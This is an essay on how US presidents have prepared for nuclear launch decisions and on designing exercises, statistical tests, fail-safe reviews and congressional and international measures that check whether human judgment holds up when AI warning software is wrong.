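*A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) examines how each president from Truman to Biden dealt with sole authority. Nine of the 14 had served in the military, mostly as junior officers. More than half had been in Congress, most of them on committees related to defense or national security. Kos and Gibbons point out that this experience did not necessarily teach them how the launch procedure works. Vice presidents have a better chance to learn. Ford, George H. W. Bush and Biden all received briefings on authenticating a nuclear order when they became vice president. Truman had also been vice president, but he knew almost nothing about the bomb when Roosevelt died.

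Kos and Gibbons conclude that presidents briefed on the plans for total nuclear war generally found them horrifying. Nixon learned that the smallest option available would use 1,750 weapons. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that recovering from a Soviet attack would mean "digging ourselves out of ashes." Such reactions help explain why presidents kept asking for smaller options. But a president could remember the death toll for years and still not know what to do on the telephone when a warning comes, or that the radar result may arrive after the options briefing.

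### Carter joins the call

In 1977 the Pentagon began rehearsing the emergency call under the code name Ivory Item. The early drills, described in records published by the National Security Archive, exposed problems that no briefing would have revealed. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had to abandon one drill because he could not get all the senior commanders onto a secure line. Brzezinski missed another because the duty officer did not call the White House switchboard at the start.

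Carter took part on October 6, 1977. Planners chose an attack by Soviet land-based missiles as the scenario because it would leave time to talk. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, recalled that more than 20 people were on the line and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he didn't know. Afterward, Brzezinski told the Pentagon to keep unnecessary people off the calls. The Pentagon also arranged a backup line and simplified the presentation of the options.

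A week later the deputy defense secretary, Charles Duncan, warned Carter that a real crisis might allow much less time. Warning time would be 17 minutes for land-based missiles and a little over five for submarine missiles. That July, an evacuation drill to the airborne command post had taken 19 minutes, which White House staff considered a good result, according to the National Security Council's *NSC Annual Report* (1977). A president who waited to reach the plane before deciding would have run out of warning time in either kind of attack.

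The same memo contains a strong argument for rehearsing with the real president. Planners had previously had to imagine what a president would want to know, and had produced a thick handbook "without a single clue from a President!" The staff who wrote the memo claimed that a president had now influenced the war plan for the first time in history. This claim deserves some caution because they were describing their own achievements, but Carter also thought he was the first president to walk through the procedures, and called this "unbelievable" in his diary. He was describing a detailed session that November, which had taken eleven months to schedule.

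Whether Carter was the first depends on what counts as taking part. The Star Tribune reports that in May 1969 officers aboard the airborne command post led Nixon through an exercise in carrying out the war plan, and that Cold War presidents spent extensive time learning about the arsenal. But the director of the Joint Staff told Brzezinski's aide in 1977 that Nixon had "avoided" the subject of the war plan and Ford had been "hardly enthusiastic," which is hard to reconcile with the latter claim.

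### Reagan watches

After the 1980 election, Carter urged Reagan to learn the procedures before taking office. Reagan received an overview from a military aide and discussed the nuclear forces with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A gunman shot him in March 1981, which may have delayed the rest of his preparation. On three successive days that November, he heard a briefing aboard the airborne command post, learned more about the nuclear football, and went through a simulated missile attack call at the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* dates his first full briefing on the war plan to February 26, 1982, 13 months after he took office.

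That briefing came just before a major exercise called Ivy League 82. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the president, while Reagan was due to watch some of the sessions. The Star Tribune reports that presidents traditionally did not play themselves because they did not want to reveal how they would respond in a real crisis. Defense secretaries normally do not take part either, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real*, but Mark Esper played himself in a simulated limited nuclear exchange with Russia in February 2020. Saxton and Cancian (2020), in *The Conventional Force Perspective*, quote the official aim of making senior officials familiar with the "mechanical process" of deciding and sending orders.

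Carter may have found a way to practice without revealing his intentions. A former Pentagon official recalled that Carter would say he had made a decision but tell nobody what it was, except perhaps Brown.

Rehearsal can also show a president which options are actually available. According to the National Security Archive, military leaders had already dismissed some of the options that Reagan had in theory, such as sparing capital cities. A president who had only been briefed might have believed that these options existed, and asking for them in a drill might have shown that staff could not carry them out.

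The evidence for these stories varies in quality:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Carter joined a simulated attack call in October 1977 | Declassified government papers |
| More than 20 people were on the line | Aaron's memory in 2024; rough notes from 1977 also mention too many assistants |
| Carter kept his practice decisions secret | One unnamed former official |
| Reagan went through a simulated call in November 1981 | A chronology in declassified briefing papers |
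| Carter's code card went to the dry cleaners, and Clinton lost his for months | Reports that Kos and Gibbons repeat |
| Later presidents did or did not rehearse | No public evidence either way |

Secrecy explains much of what is missing from the public record. After Carter's call, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told the other officers to destroy any tapes or transcripts. Later presidents may therefore have practiced more than the record shows, but their successors can't learn much from sessions that nobody was allowed to record.

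### Waking up to a warning

Staff might have to wake the president for the call, and people think more slowly and less clearly just after waking. According to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, this effect, called sleep inertia, impairs working memory, logical reasoning and decision-making, and typically wears off in 15 to 30 minutes. In some studies, performance did not stabilize until two hours after waking.

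On Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, a president woken by the call would have been awake for 8.5 to 13.5 minutes by the deadline for a decision. In an attack from a nearby submarine, the president would have been awake for less than three minutes. In either case, the president would probably have to decide before being fully alert.

The president might also sound more alert than he or she was. *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* describes a brain-imaging study in which deep areas such as the brainstem became fully active almost immediately after waking, while areas toward the front of the brain, which are involved in complex thought, took up to 15 minutes to recover.

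Sleep inertia tends to be worse when someone wakes after lost sleep, from deep sleep, or between about 3 and 5 a.m., according to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*. A long crisis would make lost sleep likely, and an alarm can come in the middle of the night, as the false alarm of June 3, 1980, did.

In an experiment fairly close to this situation, researchers woke junior officers early in the morning for a simulated crisis. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes their decision-making as markedly worse than that of a daytime comparison group, though the early hour, as well as the sudden waking, may explain part of the difference. Being half asleep doesn't make every kind of error more likely, however. The paper's own finding was that waking people at night did not make them cling more strongly to the first number they saw.

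This evidence suggests that staff should do any arithmetic for the president and repeat the main estimate, though it doesn't show how much more likely a sleepy president would be to order a mistaken launch. Staff could also wake the president earlier in a crisis, when a warning is still weak, but several such calls in a night would deprive the president of sleep and make the problem worse. It would be better to keep a senior adviser awake on every shift, ready to join the call immediately and ask questions the president had approved in advance.

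### Stress, age, medication and alcohol

Even a wide-awake president would be under extreme stress. A drill can imitate the deadline but not the belief that one's family may die within half an hour, so people who perform well in exercises may not perform as well in an attack. Fatigue could make this worse in a crisis that lasts weeks.

Age alone is a poor guide to how a particular leader would cope. People tend to react more slowly as they get older, while their general knowledge holds up better, but individuals of the same age differ widely. According to *Association between sleep inertia and cognitive performance among older adults*, sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, usually passes within 30 minutes, but its length and intensity vary drastically from person to person. A leader's staff would learn more from a single practice call at night than from an average for the leader's age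 group.

Alcohol, sleeping pills and strong painkillers can all impair judgment. Knight-Boyle mentions Kennedy's use of strong pain medication and Nixon's heavy drinking among the reasons people worry about sole authority. The concern is reasonable, but neither example shows that drink or medication changed a nuclear decision. Kennedy's medical history would have been a poor basis for predicting his choices in the Cuban missile crisis, when he rejected the Joint Chiefs' unanimous advice to bomb the Soviet missile sites and chose a blockade and diplomacy.

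A launch officer taking painkillers might have to leave duty, whereas a president taking the same drugs decides whether to step aside. Presidents have temporarily handed power to the vice president before planned sedation. A president, vice president and doctor could agree in advance on which other treatments should lead to a handover. This would help with surgery or a course of strong medication, but not if a president has had three drinks when a launch decision is needed.

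### Whether expertise helps

Practice gives people reliable instincts when they make many similar judgments and soon find out whether they were right. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, Rose McDermott, a political scientist at Brown University, notes that weather forecasters are good at predicting rain in the short term because they do it often and get immediate feedback. They find it harder to predict rarer events such as hurricanes.

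A warning officer who has dealt with hundreds of sensor faults may have good instincts about the next one, but nobody has practiced recognizing a real nuclear attack on the United States, so gut feelings about one deserve less trust. A leader may be especially tempted to rely on instincts that worked in elections or business, which don't help in judging whether a satellite reading is wrong.

It is less clear whether experts and political elites make different nuclear choices from the public. British members of Parliament and the public reacted differently to an automated nuclear threat, so leaders may not respond to a briefing as survey participants do. But this difference does not show that elites are more careful, and the officials Friedman tested at NATO defense colleges were badly overconfident. Briefers should therefore explain false alarms and base rates as carefully to leaders with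 military experience as to those without it.

The nine-country aircraft experiment suggested that a little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. An upbeat one-hour introduction could move a leader from slightly distrusting the software to relying on it too much. It would be better to have the leader spend that hour working with a tool that makes a convincing mistake, because seeing one failure seemed to protect people in the small Petrov-like experiment.

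### Leaders who trust their instincts

McDermott worries most about dominant leaders who face few institutional constraints. They tend to choose advisers for loyalty, she argues, so they rarely hear that they are wrong. Exaggerated confidence may also have helped them win power, which teaches them to trust their instincts even against the evidence. She cites simulated war games in which overconfident players were more likely to attack, a pattern stronger among men.

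The players in those games were not heads of state, and McDermott does not measure the overconfidence of any particular leader. Her argument about dictators is plausible but unproven. It also applies to elected leaders, as one of her examples shows. In 1980 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter became frustrated with him and held the decisive meetings when Vance could not attend. A president could exclude a critic from a launch call just as easily.

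McDermott recommends a checklist that leaders and advisers practice before a crisis. It would require the leader to answer certain questions, such as which values matter most, before authorizing a launch. She thinks dominant leaders might accept this because it leaves the decision in their hands. But she expects them to be the least willing to spend time on such exercises, since they see no need for help.

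Her evidence for checklists comes from hospitals, where she credits them with saving more than 100,000 lives a year. Hospitals use their checklists every day and can count the deaths, so they can find out which items work. A nuclear checklist would have no such record, and it could leave out the problem that arose, as the one used in June 1980 did. A short one would still be worth having. With only minutes to decide, a leader might have time to ask only what could show that the warning is wrong and what would be lost by waiting.

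### About ten hours of preparation

A program for leaders has to be short, or they will skip it. Asking them for a few hours has precedents. In 1977, Brown suggested that Carter and Vice President Walter Mondale spend a morning working through a slow crisis. In 1982, the Pentagon invited senior officials to a three-hour seminar on nuclear decisions, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Nobody has tested the program proposed below.

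| Session | Leader (hours) | Successor (hours) | Senior advisers (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launch procedure, the wording of warnings, and when each sensor can report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The options, their consequences, and how to wait | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Working with AI analysis that is sometimes wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seminar on a slow regional crisis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Short-warning calls, half an hour each including discussion | 2 (four calls) | 2 (four calls) | 4 (all eight calls) |
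| Total in the first year | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The leader and successor should complete the first two sessions before taking office, because an attack could come on their first day. The successor needs separate practice calls, since listening to the leader decide doesn't give them practice in deciding. Advisers would join both sets of calls and spend longer on AI, because they would have to question the analysts. In later years, the leader would spend about two hours a year on two calls and an hour's refresher.

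The confusion after Reagan was shot shows why advisers need preparation too. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered bomber crews to stay close to their aircraft, which led him and Secretary of State Alexander Haig to argue about whether the order had raised the alert level. Haig then told reporters, wrongly, that the secretary of state came right after the vice president. Kos and Gibbons report that the next day Weinberger sent the White House a copy of the directive on who was in command.

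Some of the practice warnings should be false. If every drill simulated a real attack, the leader would learn to treat every warning as true. Of the four calls, one could be a false alarm and another could remain unclear until after the deadline. One call should come at night. A partial model is Kilo, an Ivory Item drill planned for 1979, in which officers were to assess a missile warning without advance notice and react to real-world situations rather than follow a script.

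The leader could keep the final choice private, as Carter reportedly did. Instructors could still observe whether the leader asked when radar data would arrive and whether he or she invited anyone to disagree.

Ten hours of training would not prepare anyone for the fear of a real attack, prevent sleep inertia, give a reckless leader better values or lengthen the warning of a submarine attack. Leaders would forget some of what they learned, and nobody could force an unwilling president to attend. Practice might even increase overconfidence, if a leader who had handled four simulated attacks felt ready for a real one. Discussing the leader's mistakes after each call would reduce that risk, provided the staff were willing to point them out.

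### One briefing format or one for each leader

Presidents have received the war plans in different forms. The historian William Manchester wrote that the football of 1963 contained pages with color cartoons, which Kennedy's aides could use to explain the casualties quickly. When Carter saw the thick handbook, he asked for a single sheet of paper.

Carter's request shows why some tailoring is useful, since a president must understand a briefing to use it. One leader may understand a map faster than a spoken description, and another may need large print or a hearing aid.

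A briefing designed around one president's habits becomes a problem when someone else has to decide, such as the vice president after the president dies in an attack. Staff who adapt the briefing to the president's taste may also start leaving out facts the president dislikes. Software would make such omissions easier, because it could learn from the president's reactions which details to shorten or drop. Advisers who had all rehearsed one standard format would be more likely to notice missing facts.

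The content and order should therefore stay the same for everyone, while each leader chooses how to receive it. The IDA study by Chambers and colleagues recommends better visual tools alongside the voice call, which would let one leader rely on the screen and another on the officer speaking. Leaders should make these choices before a crisis, and their successors and advisers should rehearse with the adapted version. If a vice president could not tell from it how likely an attack was, or what could be lost by waiting, staff should change it back.

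## Testing whether human judgment would work

A leader can finish the training, hear a good briefing and still approve whatever the software suggests. When the software is right, an observer cannot tell automatic approval from careful judgment, because both lead to the same decision. The observer can tell them apart only when the software and the other evidence disagree.

A reviewer can create a disagreement between the software and the sensors by running exercises in pairs. The software reports an attack in exactly the same words in both exercises, but the separate sensor reports support it in one and contradict it in the other. A crew that accepts the software's report both times, or rejects it both times, is not using the sensors.

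The reviewer should also check whether the process can handle a refusal. In some exercises, the person playing the leader could reject every strike, or a watch officer could declare the software unreliable. If the exercise then stalls because nobody has prepared for this, the formal right to refuse is of little practical use.

### Designing the exercise

The scenarios should include every combination of real and false warnings with right and wrong AI assessments. People outside the crew should write the scenarios and keep the answers sealed, and the crew should not know how many warnings are false.

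Each exercise would begin with the sensor reports alone. Every officer would privately record the chance of an attack and what he or she would do, then see the software's assessment and answer again. The officers would brief the leader, who would ask questions and decide. Late evidence, such as a radar result, would then arrive, and everyone could change their answers.

Reviewers can compare each officer's answers from before and after the AI assessment to see how the software affected them. But recording a judgment first also changes behavior, as it did in the experiment with sick aliens, and could make a crew look more independent than it would be on an ordinary shift. To correct for this, some crews should see the AI assessment immediately and others should never see one, so that reviewers can compare the groups' results.

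Another group could hear the same assessment from an officer instead of from the AI, which would show whether people defer specifically to software or to any confident adviser. The Federation of American Scientists workshop recommended comparing AI with simpler alternatives, so one more group could work with an extra officer and no AI. If that group did just as well, there would be little reason to accept the software's risks.

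Exercise staff should introduce some of the errors long before the warning. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (September 2026) again warned of AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true." Staff could test this by planting a false AI-written claim in an intelligence report several days before the warning, then tracing how far it spread and whether anyone told the leader where it came from.

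Other errors should come from bad inputs to software that works properly. Agahi cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

If half of the AI assessments in an exercise were wrong, crews would quickly learn to distrust all of them. In real operations, the first serious error might come after thousands of correct assessments. A realistic exercise would therefore include a long, dull shift in which every assessment was correct, followed by one that was convincing but wrong.

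### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Share of wrong AI assessments that the crew adopts | A crew that ignores the AI may score well |
| Right advice rejected | Share of correct AI assessments that the crew overrules | A crew that always obeys the AI scores perfectly |
| Time to a decision | Seconds from the end of the briefing to the decision | A slow crew may be confused rather than careful |
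| Questions asked | Questions whose answers could have changed the decision | Leaders can learn to recite them |
| What would change their minds | Evidence each person names before the late evidence arrives | People may name it and then ignore it |

The last measure is hard to fake because staff can test a leader's answer during the exercise. If a leader says that an empty radar screen would change the decision, staff can show them one. A leader who then carries on as before either did not mean the answer or has stopped considering new evidence.

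The count of how often crews accept wrong advice should include cases where the crew was already mistaken and the AI agreed. The aircraft experiments left those cases out. Officers record a probability before and after seeing the AI's answer, so reviewers can measure the change.

Reviewers should score beliefs about the attack separately from the response to it. A president who correctly believes that missiles are coming may still have good reasons to wait, so reviewers should not count holding fire during a real attack as a failure of judgment, though they should always count launching on a false alarm as one.

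### Why one error rate is not enough

Suppose reviewers run 60 exercises of each kind, 240 in all. The table shows how many wrong conclusions each of three crews would reach. The third crew's results are invented.

| Situation | Error to count | Crew that rejects every warning | Crew that always follows the AI | Crew that checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, AI reports an attack | Wrong advice accepted | 0 | 60 | 4 |
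| False alarm, AI calls it false | Right advice rejected | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Real attack, AI reports it | Right advice rejected | 60 | 0 | 5 |
| Real attack, AI calls it false | Wrong advice accepted | 60 | 60 | 12 |

If the reviewers had tested only AI reports of an attack, the crew that rejects every warning would have accepted no wrong advice. It would look like the safest of the three, even though it would have missed every real attack. A government that promoted officers on that score would get crews that were useless for warning of an attack, and leaders might eventually stop listening to them.

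The crew that always follows the AI looks perfect in the two middle rows, where the AI is right. A demonstration by the AI's developer would probably consist mostly of such cases.

The four numbers should stay separate because some errors are worse than others. Mistaking a false alarm for an attack could start a nuclear war, whereas missing a real attack would still leave the submarines able to retaliate. Deciding how many missed attacks are as bad as one false alarm mistaken for an attack is a political choice, and a single combined score would hide it.

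### What 60 exercises without a failure can prove

Suppose a crew gets through 60 exercises of one kind without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the exercises are independent, the chance of a clean record in n exercises is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5 percent failure rate, the chance of 60 clean exercises is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. That is unlikely but quite possible. Statisticians usually report the highest failure rate that would still produce such a record 5 percent of the time, called the 95 percent upper bound:

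upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 exercises this comes to 4.9 percent. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of exercises.

| Exercises without a failure | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If ten false alarms reached a leader over several decades, and each had a 5 percent chance of leading to a launch, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 40 percent.

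The bound applies to each kind of exercise separately. If only 30 of the 60 exercises were false alarms, the bound for false alarms would be 9.5 percent. It is impossible to certify an individual president this way, because someone who followed the practice program in the previous section would take only ten calls in a four-year term. Even if every call were a false alarm and the president rejected them all, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. Exercises with many crews and stand-in leaders can test the procedure, but the president's own calls can only reveal particular mistakes.

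The exercises must also be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose ten crews each complete six exercises. If some crews always catch the error and others always miss it, the 60 exercises contain only about as much information as ten. The bound would then be 26 percent again. Varying the crews, scenario writers and types of error would make the exercises more independent.

Reviewers can learn more from failures than from successes. One failure in 60 raises the upper bound on the failure rate only to about 8 percent, but it shows that the failure can happen, and reviewers can find out how. If an exercise program never produces a failure, the exercises are probably too easy.

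Routine work could supply many more cases, since American duty officers have held more than a thousand routine conferences in a year. If crews recorded their own judgment and the software's each time, reviewers could count both kinds of error outside drills. But most of these events would be easy to judge, so a good record on them would be little evidence of how well crews would handle a convincing false attack.

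### The fear that drills leave out

All these figures come from exercises, where participants know that nobody will die and usually know that a drill is coming. In a real attack, fear could make a leader either quicker to launch or more reluctant. More exercises would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't show which effect fear would have.

Unannounced drills would restore only some of the surprise, because making people believe an attack is real would be dangerous. The crew might alert real forces, as happened in 1979, and an enemy might notice. Safe exercises need separate equipment and clear markings, from which participants can tell that they are in an exercise.

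Reviewers can still find out how quickly performance gets worse under strain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. If a crew accepts twice as much wrong advice after one night of poor sleep, its score when rested is a poor guide to a crisis lasting weeks. If tiredness makes little difference, that is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't show how the crew would perform if they expected to die.

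### Fail-safe reviews

A nuclear fail-safe review is a periodic, independent assessment of how well a country's safeguards prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. It covers the whole system, while exercises test people and procedures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks, is the main advocate of these reviews.

The model dates from the end of the Cold War, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chartered a committee under Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. The committee reported in 1992. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), it heard outside experts, used red teams (people who attack a plan to find its weaknesses) and took account of dissenting views. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits the committee with more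 than 50 steps. The clearest result was a set of coded locks for the weapons on American submarines, which the Navy apparently finished installing in 1996 or 1997. Large parts of the report are still secret, so outsiders know little about what it recommended for command and control.

Congress ordered a second review in the defense act for fiscal 2022. The Pentagon described the review's scope as the "safety, security, and reliability" of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems for warning and attack assessment, as quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s *Failsafe Review* (2022). NTI described the aim as finding ways to prevent mistaken use, including use after a false warning. The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing on it, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. That account does not describe the findings or indicate whether anyone tested how crews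 respond to wrong advice from software.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists three assumptions behind earlier reviews that may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It also raises the question of what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that people needed it to keep up.

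Exercises can help test the second assumption by measuring what people do when the AI is wrong. The other two are harder to test. A coded lock works much the same way ten years after its inspection, but an update can change an AI system overnight. Every test result should therefore include the software version, and a significant update should trigger at least some new exercises. Full reviews every few decades, like those of 1992 and 2024, would be far too infrequent.

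### A framework for deciding what to test

The Federation of American Scientists workshop found no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The Federation's memo on risk assessment proposes a standard framework to fill that gap. The framework would be written jointly by Strategic Command, the Pentagon's policy and nuclear offices, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

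Evaluators would test for invented facts and for the effects of strain on operators. They would also stage cyberattacks and observe both the software and its operators. The staged attacks are especially useful because corrupted software might give wrong advice only when an enemy wants it to, which ordinary exercises would miss.

The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defense and energy officials approve requirements for the arsenal. DARPA and the AI office could then object to a system before the government had paid for it.

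The proposal specifies what to test but sets no pass mark. It also lets Strategic Command help judge tools it wants to use. The command's staff know the work best and have to take part, but an outside group should write the scenarios and be able to report a failure directly to the defense secretary and Congress.

### What Congress can ask for

Congress already has some ways to obtain this information. According to FedLexGraph's *CHAPTER 24*, an unofficial copy of the law on nuclear posture, the defense secretary must brief the congressional defense committees by March 15 each year on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the act for fiscal 2025 adds a statement of policy on carrying out presidential orders, but it does not require anyone to measure how people judge a warning.

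The act for fiscal 2027 could go further. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 12. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the bill would create a program to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The bill would also speed up the deployment of AI models, which might lead to more incidents. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate version contains many reporting requirements and would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

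Congress apparently had not settled the final text by October 22, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging it to add safeguards.

An incident program for nuclear warning would be valuable if it counted wrong assessments that crews caught as well as those that caused harm. Otherwise Congress would hear about failures of human judgment without learning how often it worked.

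The March briefing would be a good place to present the exercise results in secret. Lawmakers could ask for the four error counts, the number of crews, the software version and any dissent among the reviewers. They should also ask who wrote the scenarios, because otherwise a department could report 60 error-free exercises that it had designed for its own crews to pass.

### What one state could show another

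A rival government would also like to see these test results, but it is unlikely to get them. If a country revealed that its crews miss one real attack in ten, an enemy could try to imitate the conditions in which they miss attacks. A country can more safely explain how it tests its crews than publish the results.

The 1992 committee suggested modest steps with Russia, including an overview of each side's command structure and a shared lexicon of command-and-control terms. A common vocabulary would be useful again. In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University called for the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control," so that they could not use the term for different degrees of automation. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that he and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wrote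 their proposals as part of a long-running unofficial dialogue.

A state could also publish who must decide, when the time allowed for the decision begins, and whether it has held an independent review. It could show visitors a mock warning center with invented data, where an officer rejects an AI assessment and the alarm stops escalating. The visitors would learn that such a procedure exists, but not whether the real center follows it.

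| Promise | What a state could show | What nobody could verify |
|---|---|---|
| No launch without a human order | Launch equipment that needs people to operate it | That there is no hidden automatic mode, and that nobody will add one |
| People check AI warnings | Written procedures, and the number and design of exercises | That crews follow the procedures in a crisis |
| The leader has a real choice | Rules that allow waiting, and forces that can survive an attack | That the leader would feel free to wait |
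| No AI in certain systems | A published policy with a list of the systems | That AI did not shape the reports those systems receive |

Physical evidence is more convincing than evidence about software because a state cannot change its physical forces overnight. A country with no missiles in silos has less reason to automate its response. Satellites can help confirm that it has none, but they cannot show which software a warning center is running.

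The promises are harder to believe because states have incentives to break them. A state that automated a nuclear threat to gain bargaining power, as Schwartz and Horowitz fear, would have to announce the change for the threat to work. Its rivals would at least know it had broken its promise, though they would learn this during a crisis. A state that automated retaliation as insurance against losing its leaders could break its promise secretly.

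Even partial evidence may be useful. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that states would assume the worst about each other, for example that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automated launch system. A credible account of who decides whether a warning leads to a launch would not disprove this, but it might make states less likely to assume it.

Fail-safe reviews avoid the problem because each state can conduct its own without a treaty or inspectors. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that workshops on the idea have been held with nongovernmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. In February 2026, 75 senior figures urged all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. But without verification, a rival has to take the other government's word that a review happened and that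 anyone acted on it.

*Arms Control Today* published two features on AI and nuclear weapons in November 2026. One, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The other, on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations, has the same title as the September event where Shanahan spoke.

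The United States and China have taken a small step in that direction. In their accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, while China affirmed that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

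The incident channel might eventually provide better evidence than another joint statement. A government that reports a mistake by its own AI gives up some prestige and perhaps some secrecy, so its rival has more reason to believe the report. The rival would still have to guess how many mistakes the government had not reported.
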